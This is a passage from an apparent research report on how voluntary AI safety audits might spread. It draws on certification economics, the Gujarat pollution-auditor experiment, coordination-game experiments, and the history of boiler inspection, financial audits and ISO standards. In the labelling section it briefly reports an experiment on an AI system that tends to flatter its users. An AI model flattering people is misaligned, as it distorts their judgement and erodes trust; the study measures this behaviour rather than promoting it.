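| 3 | 63% | 78% |
| 5 | 45% | 83% |
| 10 | 26% | Just under 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 94% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |

A single failure is expensive. If the auditor misses one of the first ten, the upper bound rises from 26% to 39%.

These counts include only unsound companies, and most companies in the example are sound, so an auditor would need about 33 audits to encounter ten unsound companies and about 100 to encounter 30. Six developers signed the White House promise in September 2026. If each had one audit a year and all used the same auditor, that auditor would reach its tenth unsound case after five or six years. If three auditors shared the work equally, each would need nearly 17 years, and by then its early cases would concern technology that nobody uses. A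 strict auditor might wait even longer, because a company that suspects it is unsound has good reason to choose another auditor.

To judge an auditor, customers also have to learn whether its past verdicts were right. If a company quietly fixes a fault the auditor found, the auditor gets no public credit, and a fault the auditor missed may never cause an accident that reveals it. Brundage and colleagues report that private contracts often limit what evaluators can disclose, so outsiders know little about particular audits. They add that evaluators seldom specify what would count as passing or failing, which makes it hard to check their past verdicts.

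Fields with far more data also have trouble telling good performers from bad ones. According to Dranove and Jin, a US government comparison of hospital death rates could identify only 3% of hospitals as clearly better or worse than the rest, because deaths are rare. American public schools usually have fewer than 100 pupils in a grade, so the 95% confidence interval around a school's average test score is as wide as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the score distribution.

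The table overstates the problem in one respect, because customers can judge an auditor by more than its score. METR's published review of Anthropic's sabotage report set out its reasoning and disagreements, so an expert reader can assess the work without waiting for an accident. One audit may also test dozens of separate claims, and each adds to the record, although an auditor who misreads one claim may misread others for the same reason. Researchers could also plant known faults in a test system and see which auditors find them. Many local motor vehicle departments similarly send anonymous testers to check their smog inspectors. But few buyers of AI systems have the expertise to assess a review, and finding planted faults is weak evidence that an auditor would stand up to an important client.

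### Clients first or record first

Suppose a hospital group will buy only from a developer it is at least 90% confident is sound. In the example, a pass gives it that confidence only if it believes the auditor misses fewer than about 25% of unsound companies. To believe that, a cautious group would want to see the auditor catch at least eleven unsound companies without missing any. Until then, a pass won't win the developer a sale to the group, so developers that want such customers have no commercial reason to hire the auditor, and without clients it can't build that record.

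Some developer has to pay for the early audits, which don't win it any customers. It bears the whole cost, while later clients, including its competitors, get an auditor whose passes are credible. Each developer would therefore prefer that the others go first, as in the models of waiting, but here they are also waiting for the auditor to become credible.

If two auditors are equally skilled, the one that happens to get the first few clients gains a track record, which helps it attract more clients and pull further ahead. Developers then compete for the time of a few well-known auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people specialise in evaluating frontier AI safety, including roughly 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

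New auditors have some ways round the problem. Donors can cover the early losses, as they have for METR. A firm can rely on a reputation from other work, as Accenture does when it moves from consulting into AI evaluation, though success in consulting is poor evidence that a firm will miss few faults in AI systems. Some clients may want an audit mainly to find faults they can fix. They can judge the auditor by what it finds, so they don't need others to trust it. New auditors might do better to look for such clients first.

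### When the audited company pays

In many industries, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that when sellers pay for certification, even an honest certifier can have a financial reason to reveal very little. In a class of markets with one certifier and sellers who know their own quality, the certifier earns the most by announcing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

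Unravelling can also hurt the companies. Suppose quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100, and a single auditor gives the same certificate to every developer that pays. Customers value a certified developer at 50, the average. If they assume uncertified developers are worthless, each developer will pay nearly 50 for a certificate, even though it contains no information. The auditor then keeps almost everything customers are willing to pay.

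This outcome requires customers to punish companies that have no certificate, which few AI customers do today. It becomes a danger later, once audits are normal and a company without one looks suspicious. The result also assumes that quality is fixed in advance. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) explains that when producers choose how much to invest in quality, certifiers have to reveal some information to give producers a reason to invest. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

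*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) replaces Lizzeri's well-informed sellers with sellers that don't know their own quality, which is closer to a frontier developer's position. Only the seller sees the test result, and buyers can't tell whether a seller without a certificate took the test. The certifier earns the most by setting a fee at which only some sellers buy the test. If every seller bought it, buyers would assume that a seller without a certificate had a bad result. When only some do, a seller can hide a bad result and still get a reasonable price. This makes the test more valuable to sellers, so the certifier can charge more for it.

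In the same model, a less precise test can give the market more information, because the certifier charges less for it and more sellers take it and publish the result. Asseyer and Weksler compare US municipal bonds, which are rated on a fine scale, with dishwashers, which can carry the simple Energy Star label. Only about half of the bonds have a rating, while the label covers 96% of the US dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, but the model still gives a reason to doubt that the most detailed audit standard will do the most good, and a reason to agree before an audit begins that its result will be public.

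Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that buyers learn more when the seller pays for an audit than when the buyer does. When sellers commission audits, a seller without one has chosen not to have it, and buyers can hold that against the seller. A missing audit reveals nothing about the seller if commissioning it was up to the buyer. But the advantage of seller payment depends on buyers noticing that an audit is missing, so it disappears under the same conditions that stop unravelling.

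### The credit-rating case

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Scholl uses this episode to warn about AI auditors in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. If an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to give the top grade would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

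Besides being influenced by payment, the agencies honestly underestimated the risk in pools of mortgages from different regions, and auditors of a new technology could make the same kind of mistake. Generous ratings were not necessarily worthless, though. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, model an agency whose inflated ratings still give lenders some information, much as a pass from the lenient auditor above still adds three points.

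Shopping around for auditors can make a pass less informative even when every auditor is honest. Suppose an unsound developer can hire three strict auditors, each with an independent 20% chance of missing its problem, and publish only a favourable result. Its chance of getting at least one pass is about 49%. Customers who know that developers can do this should be only about 83% confident that a developer with a pass is sound, instead of 92%. Their confidence would be close to what it was after a pass from the unknown auditor.

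Competition, which helps in Lizzeri's model, can also do harm. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) modelled agencies that may understate risk to win business, issuers that buy only the most favourable ratings, and investors who are too trusting. They found that competition among agencies can make the market less efficient. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take ratings at face value, and when the agencies expect inflation to damage their reputation less.

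### Whether reputation restrains an auditor

The usual reply is that an auditor caught flattering its clients would lose the credibility they pay for. This reply rests on an argument by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler. In *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, Rasmusen (1989) summarises their argument that sellers keep quality high because they expect future prices to exceed their costs and don't want to lose those profits.

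Suppose an auditor values its future profits at 10 and could gain 2 now by passing an unsound client. If exposure would end its business, it stays honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 20%. A new auditor might value its future profits at only 4 because it may not survive anyway, so the chance of exposure would have to be above 50% to keep it honest. The auditors that customers have least reason to trust may therefore also have the weakest incentive to be honest. Fierce price competition also weakens this incentive by reducing future profits.

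The evidence is mixed on whether auditors suffer for poor work. Clients abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the collapse of Enron, whose books it had audited. But Scholl notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. Dranove and Jin describe smog inspectors who may pass failing cars because a reputation for easy passes attracts customers. They also cite a finding that websites certified by the privacy company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe had issued its seals with little checking.

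A good track record doesn't guarantee honest audits either. Outsiders need a long time to tell an honest error from a deliberate one, so a certifier can profit by being accurate for years and then using its reputation to sell inaccurate certifications. In another model that Dranove and Jin review, reputation disciplines rating agencies only if a large part of their income comes from rating simple assets. An auditor that works only on frontier AI has no equivalent simple work.

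How strongly reputation restrains AI auditors depends mostly on how likely their mistakes are to be exposed. Developers replace their models so quickly that a wrong verdict may go out of date before anyone disproves it. But many outside researchers test the public models, and an auditor that vouched for a safeguard would be embarrassed if they broke it a week later. Claims about internal models, security and company decisions don't get this outside testing, though they are the claims outsiders most need an auditor to check.

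Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on evaluators, because even those funded by donors need a developer's permission to see the developer's next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may push evaluators to soften their conclusions. They recommend research into other sources of payment, such as insurers or funds run by a regulator, but don't yet endorse any, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

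## What controlled experiments show about waiting, disclosure and auditor incentives

The best test so far of a different way to pay auditors comes from pollution control in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat to change the audit rules for about half of a group of factories, then compared those factories with the rest over two years. Other researchers have used laboratory and online experiments to study how buyers react to missing information, and how groups escape a bad situation that nobody wants to be the first to leave. None of these experiments involved an audit of a frontier AI developer.

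### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. An audit firm visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

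The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to use these private auditors. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
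- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings had matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

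| Share of pollution readings | Old system: auditors' reports | Old system: repeat measurements | New system: auditors' reports | New system: repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within it (75% to 100% of the limit) | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. They also reported far too many readings just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but in repeat measurements, 59% of plants exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

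The result can't be due to better auditors choosing to join the new system. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. This is a warning against judging AI evaluators by reputation alone, because a firm may be honest under one contract and lenient under another.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this is weaker evidence because it compares two years rather than randomly chosen groups. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient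 if they weren't assigned at random. Higher fees alone would probably have changed little, since unsupervised auditors could have kept the money without doing better audits.

### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

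The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were the ones furthest above it. They probably had the most reason to act, since the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties for smaller violations. It issued a closure notice or cut off power more than 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over. Truthful audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a serious penalty. An AI developer might likewise leave a fault unfixed after an accurate audit if no customer, insurer or government would act on the finding.

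Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment's main limit for voluntary audits is that Gujarat's audits were compulsory, so it shows how to make audits more truthful but not how to persuade a company to have one. A plant that did not file a report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of plants filed nothing in a typical year, with no clear difference between the two systems. The researchers suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. A plant that could buy a clean report for 24,000 rupees had no reason to volunteer for a stricter audit. Rules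 like the experiment's could discourage companies from volunteering for AI audits unless their customers value the stricter audit more.

### How buyers respond to silence and to certificates

In theory, buyers who assume the worst about a silent seller force good companies to disclose. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this idea in which participants played for cash. One player had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and another decided how to respond. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. On average they correctly predicted how the others would react, and they withheld more when they expected to benefit from it.

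Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out what an unaudited company was hiding. A bank that buys many AI systems and records their failures might learn faster. The experiment therefore supports the earlier explanation of why unravelling stops.

Few experiments seem to have studied how buyers respond to AI audits. The closest ones test certificates and labels on ordinary users. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and had to decide how much of it an adviser should invest. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Another read that TÜV, a German organisation known for inspecting cars, had certified the AI. A third read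 that a mathematical proof guaranteed the AI worked as intended, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust in the AI adviser, which averaged 3.16 on a five-point scale with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investment rose from €51,673 with no assurance to €54,454 with the certificate and €56,020 with the proof, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Participants who trusted the adviser more invested more. Reading later that the investment had made or lost money affected their trust much more than the certificate or the proof did.

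The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. With about 130 people in each group, the results are compatible with the certificate lowering the average investment by €5,000 or raising it by €10,000. Participants invested imaginary money and were told that the certificate did not ensure that the AI functioned correctly. This warning may have weakened the certificate's effect, but an honest summary of an AAL-1 audit would need a similar one.

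*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one earlier study in which labels increased users' trust in AI and another that found no evidence that they did. Tausch and colleagues describe research on early online shopping in which a seal about a website's business and security practices led shoppers to expect better products. Customers could misread an AI audit in the same way, for instance by taking a finding of low sabotage risk to mean that the model gives accurate answers.

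Unfavourable labels have had small effects too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who used an AI system that tended to flatter them. A label that only identified the system as AI made no detectable difference. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects lowered people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of returning to it by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. These labels did little to reduce the influence of the system's advice.

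Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' self-assessment, and even to direct testing by the government. But survey respondents don't have to act on their preferences, and a developer deciding whether to pay for an audit needs to know whether customers would switch to an audited product or pay more for it. None of these experiments tested that on the buyers most likely to read an audit report, such as hospital purchasing departments and insurers.

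### How groups get stuck and how they escape

Researchers can't use historical cases of sudden social change to identify which models can predict tipping, as Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler point out in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. But in a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and repeat the same situation with many groups.

The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each person got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. But a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

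This is called a weak-link game because the least ambitious member sets the result for everyone. By the tenth round, the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups, and 72% of people were choosing it. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that other researchers saw the same collapse with as few as six people. But pairs who stayed together usually reached the best outcome.

A weak-link game requires more cooperation than the assurance game described earlier, in which a company benefited from an audit once three of its five rivals had one. AI audits would resemble a weak-link game if an accident at one unaudited company could destroy public confidence in all the companies.

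Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, looked for ways to help groups that were already stuck at low effort. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into about 60 "firms" of four employees, who each chose how many of their 40 weekly hours to spend on a task. The lowest choice determined everyone's bonus. For the first ten rounds, the bonus rate was so low that an employee moving from zero hours to ten would lose 50 points if anyone stayed at zero, and gain only 10 if all the others moved too. To break even on average, the employee had to be about 94% sure that each colleague would also move. At least one employee chose zero in 71% of cases over those rounds.

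The researchers then raised the bonus in most of the firms. At the highest rate, an employee who made the same move would still lose 50 points if anyone stayed at zero but would gain 90 if all the others moved too, so the employee had to be only about 71% sure that each colleague would move. Coordination improved, and small increases worked as well as large ones. When the researchers later cut the bonus, most of the improvement remained. Stopping the game and restarting it with the same bonus did not help. Brandts and Cooper concluded that the increase worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move at the same time. Many employees who ignored the increase at first followed once they saw colleagues working more.

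This is the best experimental support for subsidising a few early audits and then withdrawing the money. It also supports making those audits public. Employees in the main experiment could see everyone's choices, and in related work Brandts and Cooper found that stuck groups were much less likely to recover when people could see only the lowest choice. But the main experiment's payoffs made it worthwhile to continue once everyone had joined, and nobody knows whether AI companies would also find it worthwhile.

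Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the experiments that followed Van Huyck and colleagues and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, in laboratories and outside them. In several experiments, groups also did better when members could announce what they intended to do. Another approach was to start with a small group that coordinated well and then add people who knew its record. For audits, this approach would favour an early agreement between two or three developers over an attempt to sign up the whole industry at once.

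A company's promise to get an audit is less convincing if the company would gain from being believed even if it broke the promise. Suppose two companies each get 1,000 if both have audits, and a company audited alone gets nothing. If a company without an audit gets 800 whatever its rival does, it has no reason to lie about its plans. If it instead gets 900 when its rival has an audit and 700 when the rival doesn't, it benefits from the rival's audit whether or not it gets one itself, so its promise is less credible. In experiments with payoffs like these, communication helped less in the second case. AI companies may well be in that position, since one company's audit could benefit its rivals by reassuring the public about all of them or by slowing the audited company down.

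### How large a committed minority has to be

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examines how a few determined people can overturn an established habit. The researchers put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative name.

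When these committed people made up less than 25% of the group, only 6% of the other members, on average, were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed, so almost identical groups had very different outcomes, as in Granovetter's example.

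Centola and colleagues say that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their model, it rises with the number of past meetings people take into account. If the result applied directly to six AI developers, two committed companies would be enough to bring in the other four. But participants lost nothing by switching names once their partners had switched, while every company that follows the first two still has to pay for an audit, open its records and perhaps delay a product. The committed people in the experiment also never gave up, however much they lost, whereas a company could drop its commitment after a change of chief executive or a bad quarter.

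### From students and factories to a few large rivals

Some features of frontier AI make coordination easier than it was in the laboratory. The companies know one another, can talk, and can often see what the others have done. There are also few of them, although laboratory groups of four and six people still failed to coordinate.

Brandts and Cooper's students took home about $25 each and could try a risky choice again a few minutes later. An AI company has more at stake and can't try out an AAL-2 audit so quickly or cheaply. This makes conditions less favourable for AI companies, since Devetag and Ortmann list cheap experimentation among the things that help groups coordinate. Devetag and Ortmann also criticise researchers in this field for making little effort to match their experiments to real conditions.

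The most important difference between the weak-link and naming experiments and the AI industry is competition. No participant in those experiments gained when another did badly, but an AI developer may gain customers when a rival delays a release or publishes an embarrassing finding. If that gain is large enough, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, which neither a signal to move together nor a committed minority would resolve. Experiments in which the first to finish takes most of the money would be a closer match.

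The Gujarat experiment involved real businesses and real penalties, so its results on auditors are easier to apply. But the state had 42 private audit firms working for the plants in the first year, enough to assign them at random, while frontier AI has only a few qualified evaluators. AI auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Where auditors need that time, as in financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. They think auditors may protect their reputations more carefully in a market with only a few firms, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

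Repeat measurements would be harder to use for some AI safety claims than for others. Two technicians can measure the same chimney a few days apart and expect similar figures, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's tendency to sabotage its users. A second team could still rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests, or interview some of the same staff again, if the developer kept the tested version of the model available and gave the team access.

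## How voluntary audits and safety standards spread in older industries

Most American public companies had auditors before federal law required them. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) found in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* that the share with an audit rose from under 30% in 1900 to about 80% in 1933, the year before audits became compulsory. British boiler owners were much slower to accept inspectors. Fifteen years after the first inspection scheme began, it and its competitors covered fewer than one boiler in five. These historical cases involve real firms over decades, which no laboratory can reproduce, but causes are harder to identify because nobody assigned the firms to groups at random.

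### Boiler inspection in Britain and Germany

Recorded boiler explosions killed 209 people in Britain in the 1840s and 486 in the 1850s. The engineer William Fairbairn proposed that manufacturers jointly employ inspectors, and in 1855 he helped found what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, the founders invited 635 steam users and enrolled 271. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The inspectors gave advice but could not order repairs. Fairbairn said he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

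Some owners stayed out because the association paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. From 1859, insurance companies offered both inspection and cover. The association argued that insurance encouraged carelessness, but it lost so much business that it introduced its own guarantee in 1864. Insurance didn't always lead to better inspection. Owners often bought a small policy, perhaps for £100, just to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes decided that such a small risk wasn't worth a visit.

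By 1870, independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The inspected boilers were probably among the safest, since evidence to a parliamentary committee suggested that the owners who paid for inspection were mostly careful already. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but could not stop the owner from using it. Many clients also refused to halt production for a full examination, so the insurer had to drop them or inspect only the outside of the boiler. Evaluators who get a few days with an AI model before its release face a similar choice between a limited evaluation and none.

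Owners had little to fear from the courts because injured workers could rarely win damages. One boiler-maker told the committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

The private inspection bodies also helped to keep compulsory inspection away. In 1869, directors of one insurer lobbied members of Parliament while Parliament was considering a bill for government inspection. The chairman of the parliamentary committee that later rejected compulsory inspection also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The law that Parliament passed in 1882 provided only for inquiries after explosions. Bartrip concludes that the association almost certainly delayed government action, and that voluntary inspection never brought explosions under control because owners could decline it. Deaths did fall, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 in 1885,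 even though the number of boilers was rising. But stronger steel, better construction and a new law on employers' liability may explain the fall just as well as inspection does.

Germany's boiler inspection associations began after a brewery boiler exploded in Mannheim in 1865, killing its attendant. A year later, 22 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the first of the organisations now known as TÜV. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends this association as a model for AI but leaves out its slow start. *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history by Meile der Innovationen, reports that few owners wanted to join until 1868, when the trade ministry of Baden, the state that included Mannheim, called on all of them to do so. The association could employ its first engineer, Carl Isambert,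 only after that.

On his first tour Isambert found many dangerous faults, including safety valves wedged shut. A year later he reported no acute risk of explosion in any boiler he had inspected. Other cities copied the idea, and within ten years Germany had about twenty associations.

Prussia, the largest German state, already required boiler inspections by its own officials. In 1872 it agreed to accept inspections by the associations' engineers instead, according to Lundgreen's *German technical associations between science, industry, and the state, 1860-1914* (1980). Prussian owners still had to have their boilers inspected, but they could choose between a government inspector and one from a body they helped to run. In October 1872, textile manufacturers founded the association that became TÜV Rheinland. In 1900 the associations gained a monopoly on boiler inspection. By then there were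 28 of them, with 273 engineers responsible for 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV Nord's *A brief history of the steam engine*.

The German associations had no common standard for their first 15 years. Each expert decided what counted as a sound boiler until the associations agreed on rules for testing materials in 1881. So AI audits could probably spread before anyone agrees on a full standard, though customers would struggle to compare the results.

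TÜV Nord, which descends from these associations, also says that the Manchester association's members had a tenth as many boiler accidents as Prussia did under its official inspectors. Even if the figure is right, much of the difference could be because careful owners were more likely to join.

According to TÜV Nord, the Magdeburg association began offering to train boiler operators in 1874, but factory owners objected to the cost and the lost working time. In 1885 a competition showed that trained operators needed only half as much coal to make the same amount of steam. Owners then rushed to book courses to cut their fuel bills, and their boilers became safer as a result. AI auditors might win clients in the same way if they also found expensive faults unrelated to safety.

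### Insurers that inspect what they insure

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, brought boiler insurance to the United States. According to Munich Re, the founders expected insurance to give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and to guarantee that the inspection was good. An insurer has more to lose from a poor inspection than an auditor who only collects a fee, because the insurer may have to pay for the damage if it misses a crack and the boiler explodes.

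Fitch wrote in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, around 1916, that boiler insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. He warned that insurers that cut this spending risked increasing their losses by much more than they saved. His figures for 1915 list about 179,000 boiler defects, about 22,000 of them dangerous.

Boiler inspection and insurance grew slowly. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had 2,500 boilers in its care in April 1869, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. It had no American competitor until 1883, and that one soon failed. By about 1916, thirteen insurers were selling boiler policies. In the meantime, many boilers were uninsured. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the United States in 1880, 14 years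 after Hartford went into business.

Country districts had 1,985 of the 2,142 boiler explosions reported between 1886 and 1896, according to a trade article preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes. The article also describes repeated failures to pass state inspection laws in the 1890s. Legislators worried about the many portable boilers on farms and at oil wells, and the people who most needed inspection opposed it most strongly. Massachusetts endorsed a set of boiler rules after an accident in 1906. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* dates the engineering society's first national boiler code to 1914, nearly half a century after Hartford began.

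In 1894, with backing from fire insurers, the electrical engineer William Henry Merrill opened a laboratory in Chicago that provided a similar service for electrical goods. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Manufacturers paid to have their products tested, and insurers and local building inspectors came to expect the UL mark. A manufacturer could need the mark even if shoppers never looked for it, because an insurer could refuse a policy and an inspector could refuse a permit.

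### Company accounts before the law required audits

Bourveau and colleagues searched the surviving annual reports of 1,528 American public companies for auditors' statements. The share with an audit rose steadily for three decades, and the legal requirement of 1934 added at most eight percentage points. George Benston's 1969 study of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had already suggested that audit rates were high before the law. Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for evidence of voluntary audits as far back as the English merchant guilds.

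The usual explanation is that outside investors worry about what a company's managers will do with their money, so managers who want that money have a reason to pay someone to check their figures. Shocks seem to have helped too. Audit rates tended to rise after corporate scandals, and existing companies began switching to audits a little faster from 1929, the year of the stock market crash. In April 1932 the New York Stock Exchange began asking companies applying for a listing to commit to yearly audits.

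Companies tended to choose auditors that had many other clients, knew their industry and had an office nearby. The ten largest auditors did 68% of the audits in the sample. Some of the leading auditors, including Price Waterhouse, came from Britain, where the profession was older, so they probably already had some track record.

The companies that never had an audit were, on average, larger and more profitable than the rest and more likely to pay dividends. They may have had less need to impress new investors. A frontier AI developer with investors already competing to fund it could refuse audits for the same reason.

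As audits became normal, auditors also began to promise less. A court ruled in 1931 that outsiders could sue an auditor for gross negligence as well as for fraud. Auditors moved from vouching for a company's financial position towards giving a narrower opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. AI auditors who expect lawsuits may narrow their claims too, so outsiders could learn less from each audit even as the number of audits rises.

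The voluntary audits also influenced the law. Accountants told Congress that almost all companies on the New York exchange already had independent auditors, according to the SEC Historical Society. Lawmakers had considered using government auditors but left the work to private firms.

### Customers and funders that ask for a certificate

Two families of management standards spread quickly in the 1990s, although no general law required them. ISO 9000, first published in 1987, sets out how a company should manage quality, and ISO 14001, published in 1996, sets out how it should manage its effects on the environment. An outside certifier checks that the company follows the required procedures, but not that its products are good or its emissions low. The International Organization for Standardization counted about 28,000 ISO 9000 certificates in early 1993 and more than 400,000 at the end of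 2000.

Charles Corbett argued in 2006 that supply chains spread ISO 9000 around the world. European companies were the first to adopt it in large numbers, and they then required it of their suppliers, including those abroad. Those suppliers required it of their own suppliers, so the standard reached firms that sold nothing to Europe. In a 2002 paper, Isin Guler and two co-authors tracked its spread through 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They found that governments and foreign multinationals pressed firms to adopt it, and that firms also copied competitors in other countries that sold to the same markets.

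Even a certificate that is easy to get can do some good. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with environmental regulations.

AI developers sell to large businesses that could make similar demands, but these customers have less power over their suppliers. A car maker can usually find another supplier of brackets, while a bank that wants one of the best AI models has only a few companies to choose from. If none of them has had a thorough audit, the bank can't switch to one that has.

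The government eventually became the decisive customer for American hospitals. The American College of Surgeons began inspecting hospitals in 1918. Only 89 of the 692 in its first survey met its minimum standard, and the college burned the list to keep it from newspapers. By 1950 it had approved more than 3,200. The Joint Commission, an accrediting body set up in 1951, took over the programme. When Congress created Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, in 1965, it treated accredited hospitals as meeting most of the conditions for payment. Hospitals could ask for a state inspection instead, so accreditation remained formally voluntary, but any hospital that wanted Medicare payments now needed one or the other.

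### Industries that share one reputation

The public tends to blame a whole industry for one company's accident. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash points out that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people distrust or think unsafe.

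The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

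*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. It used US government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. It gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted counted as dirty for its type. The sample included 130 participating firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, which owned about a third of the plants.

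Participating firms were larger and better known than non-participants and depended more on chemicals. They also polluted more, both because their plants were dirtier than similar plants and because they worked in more polluting branches of the industry. After the programme began, their emissions relative to similar plants improved more slowly than those of non-participants.

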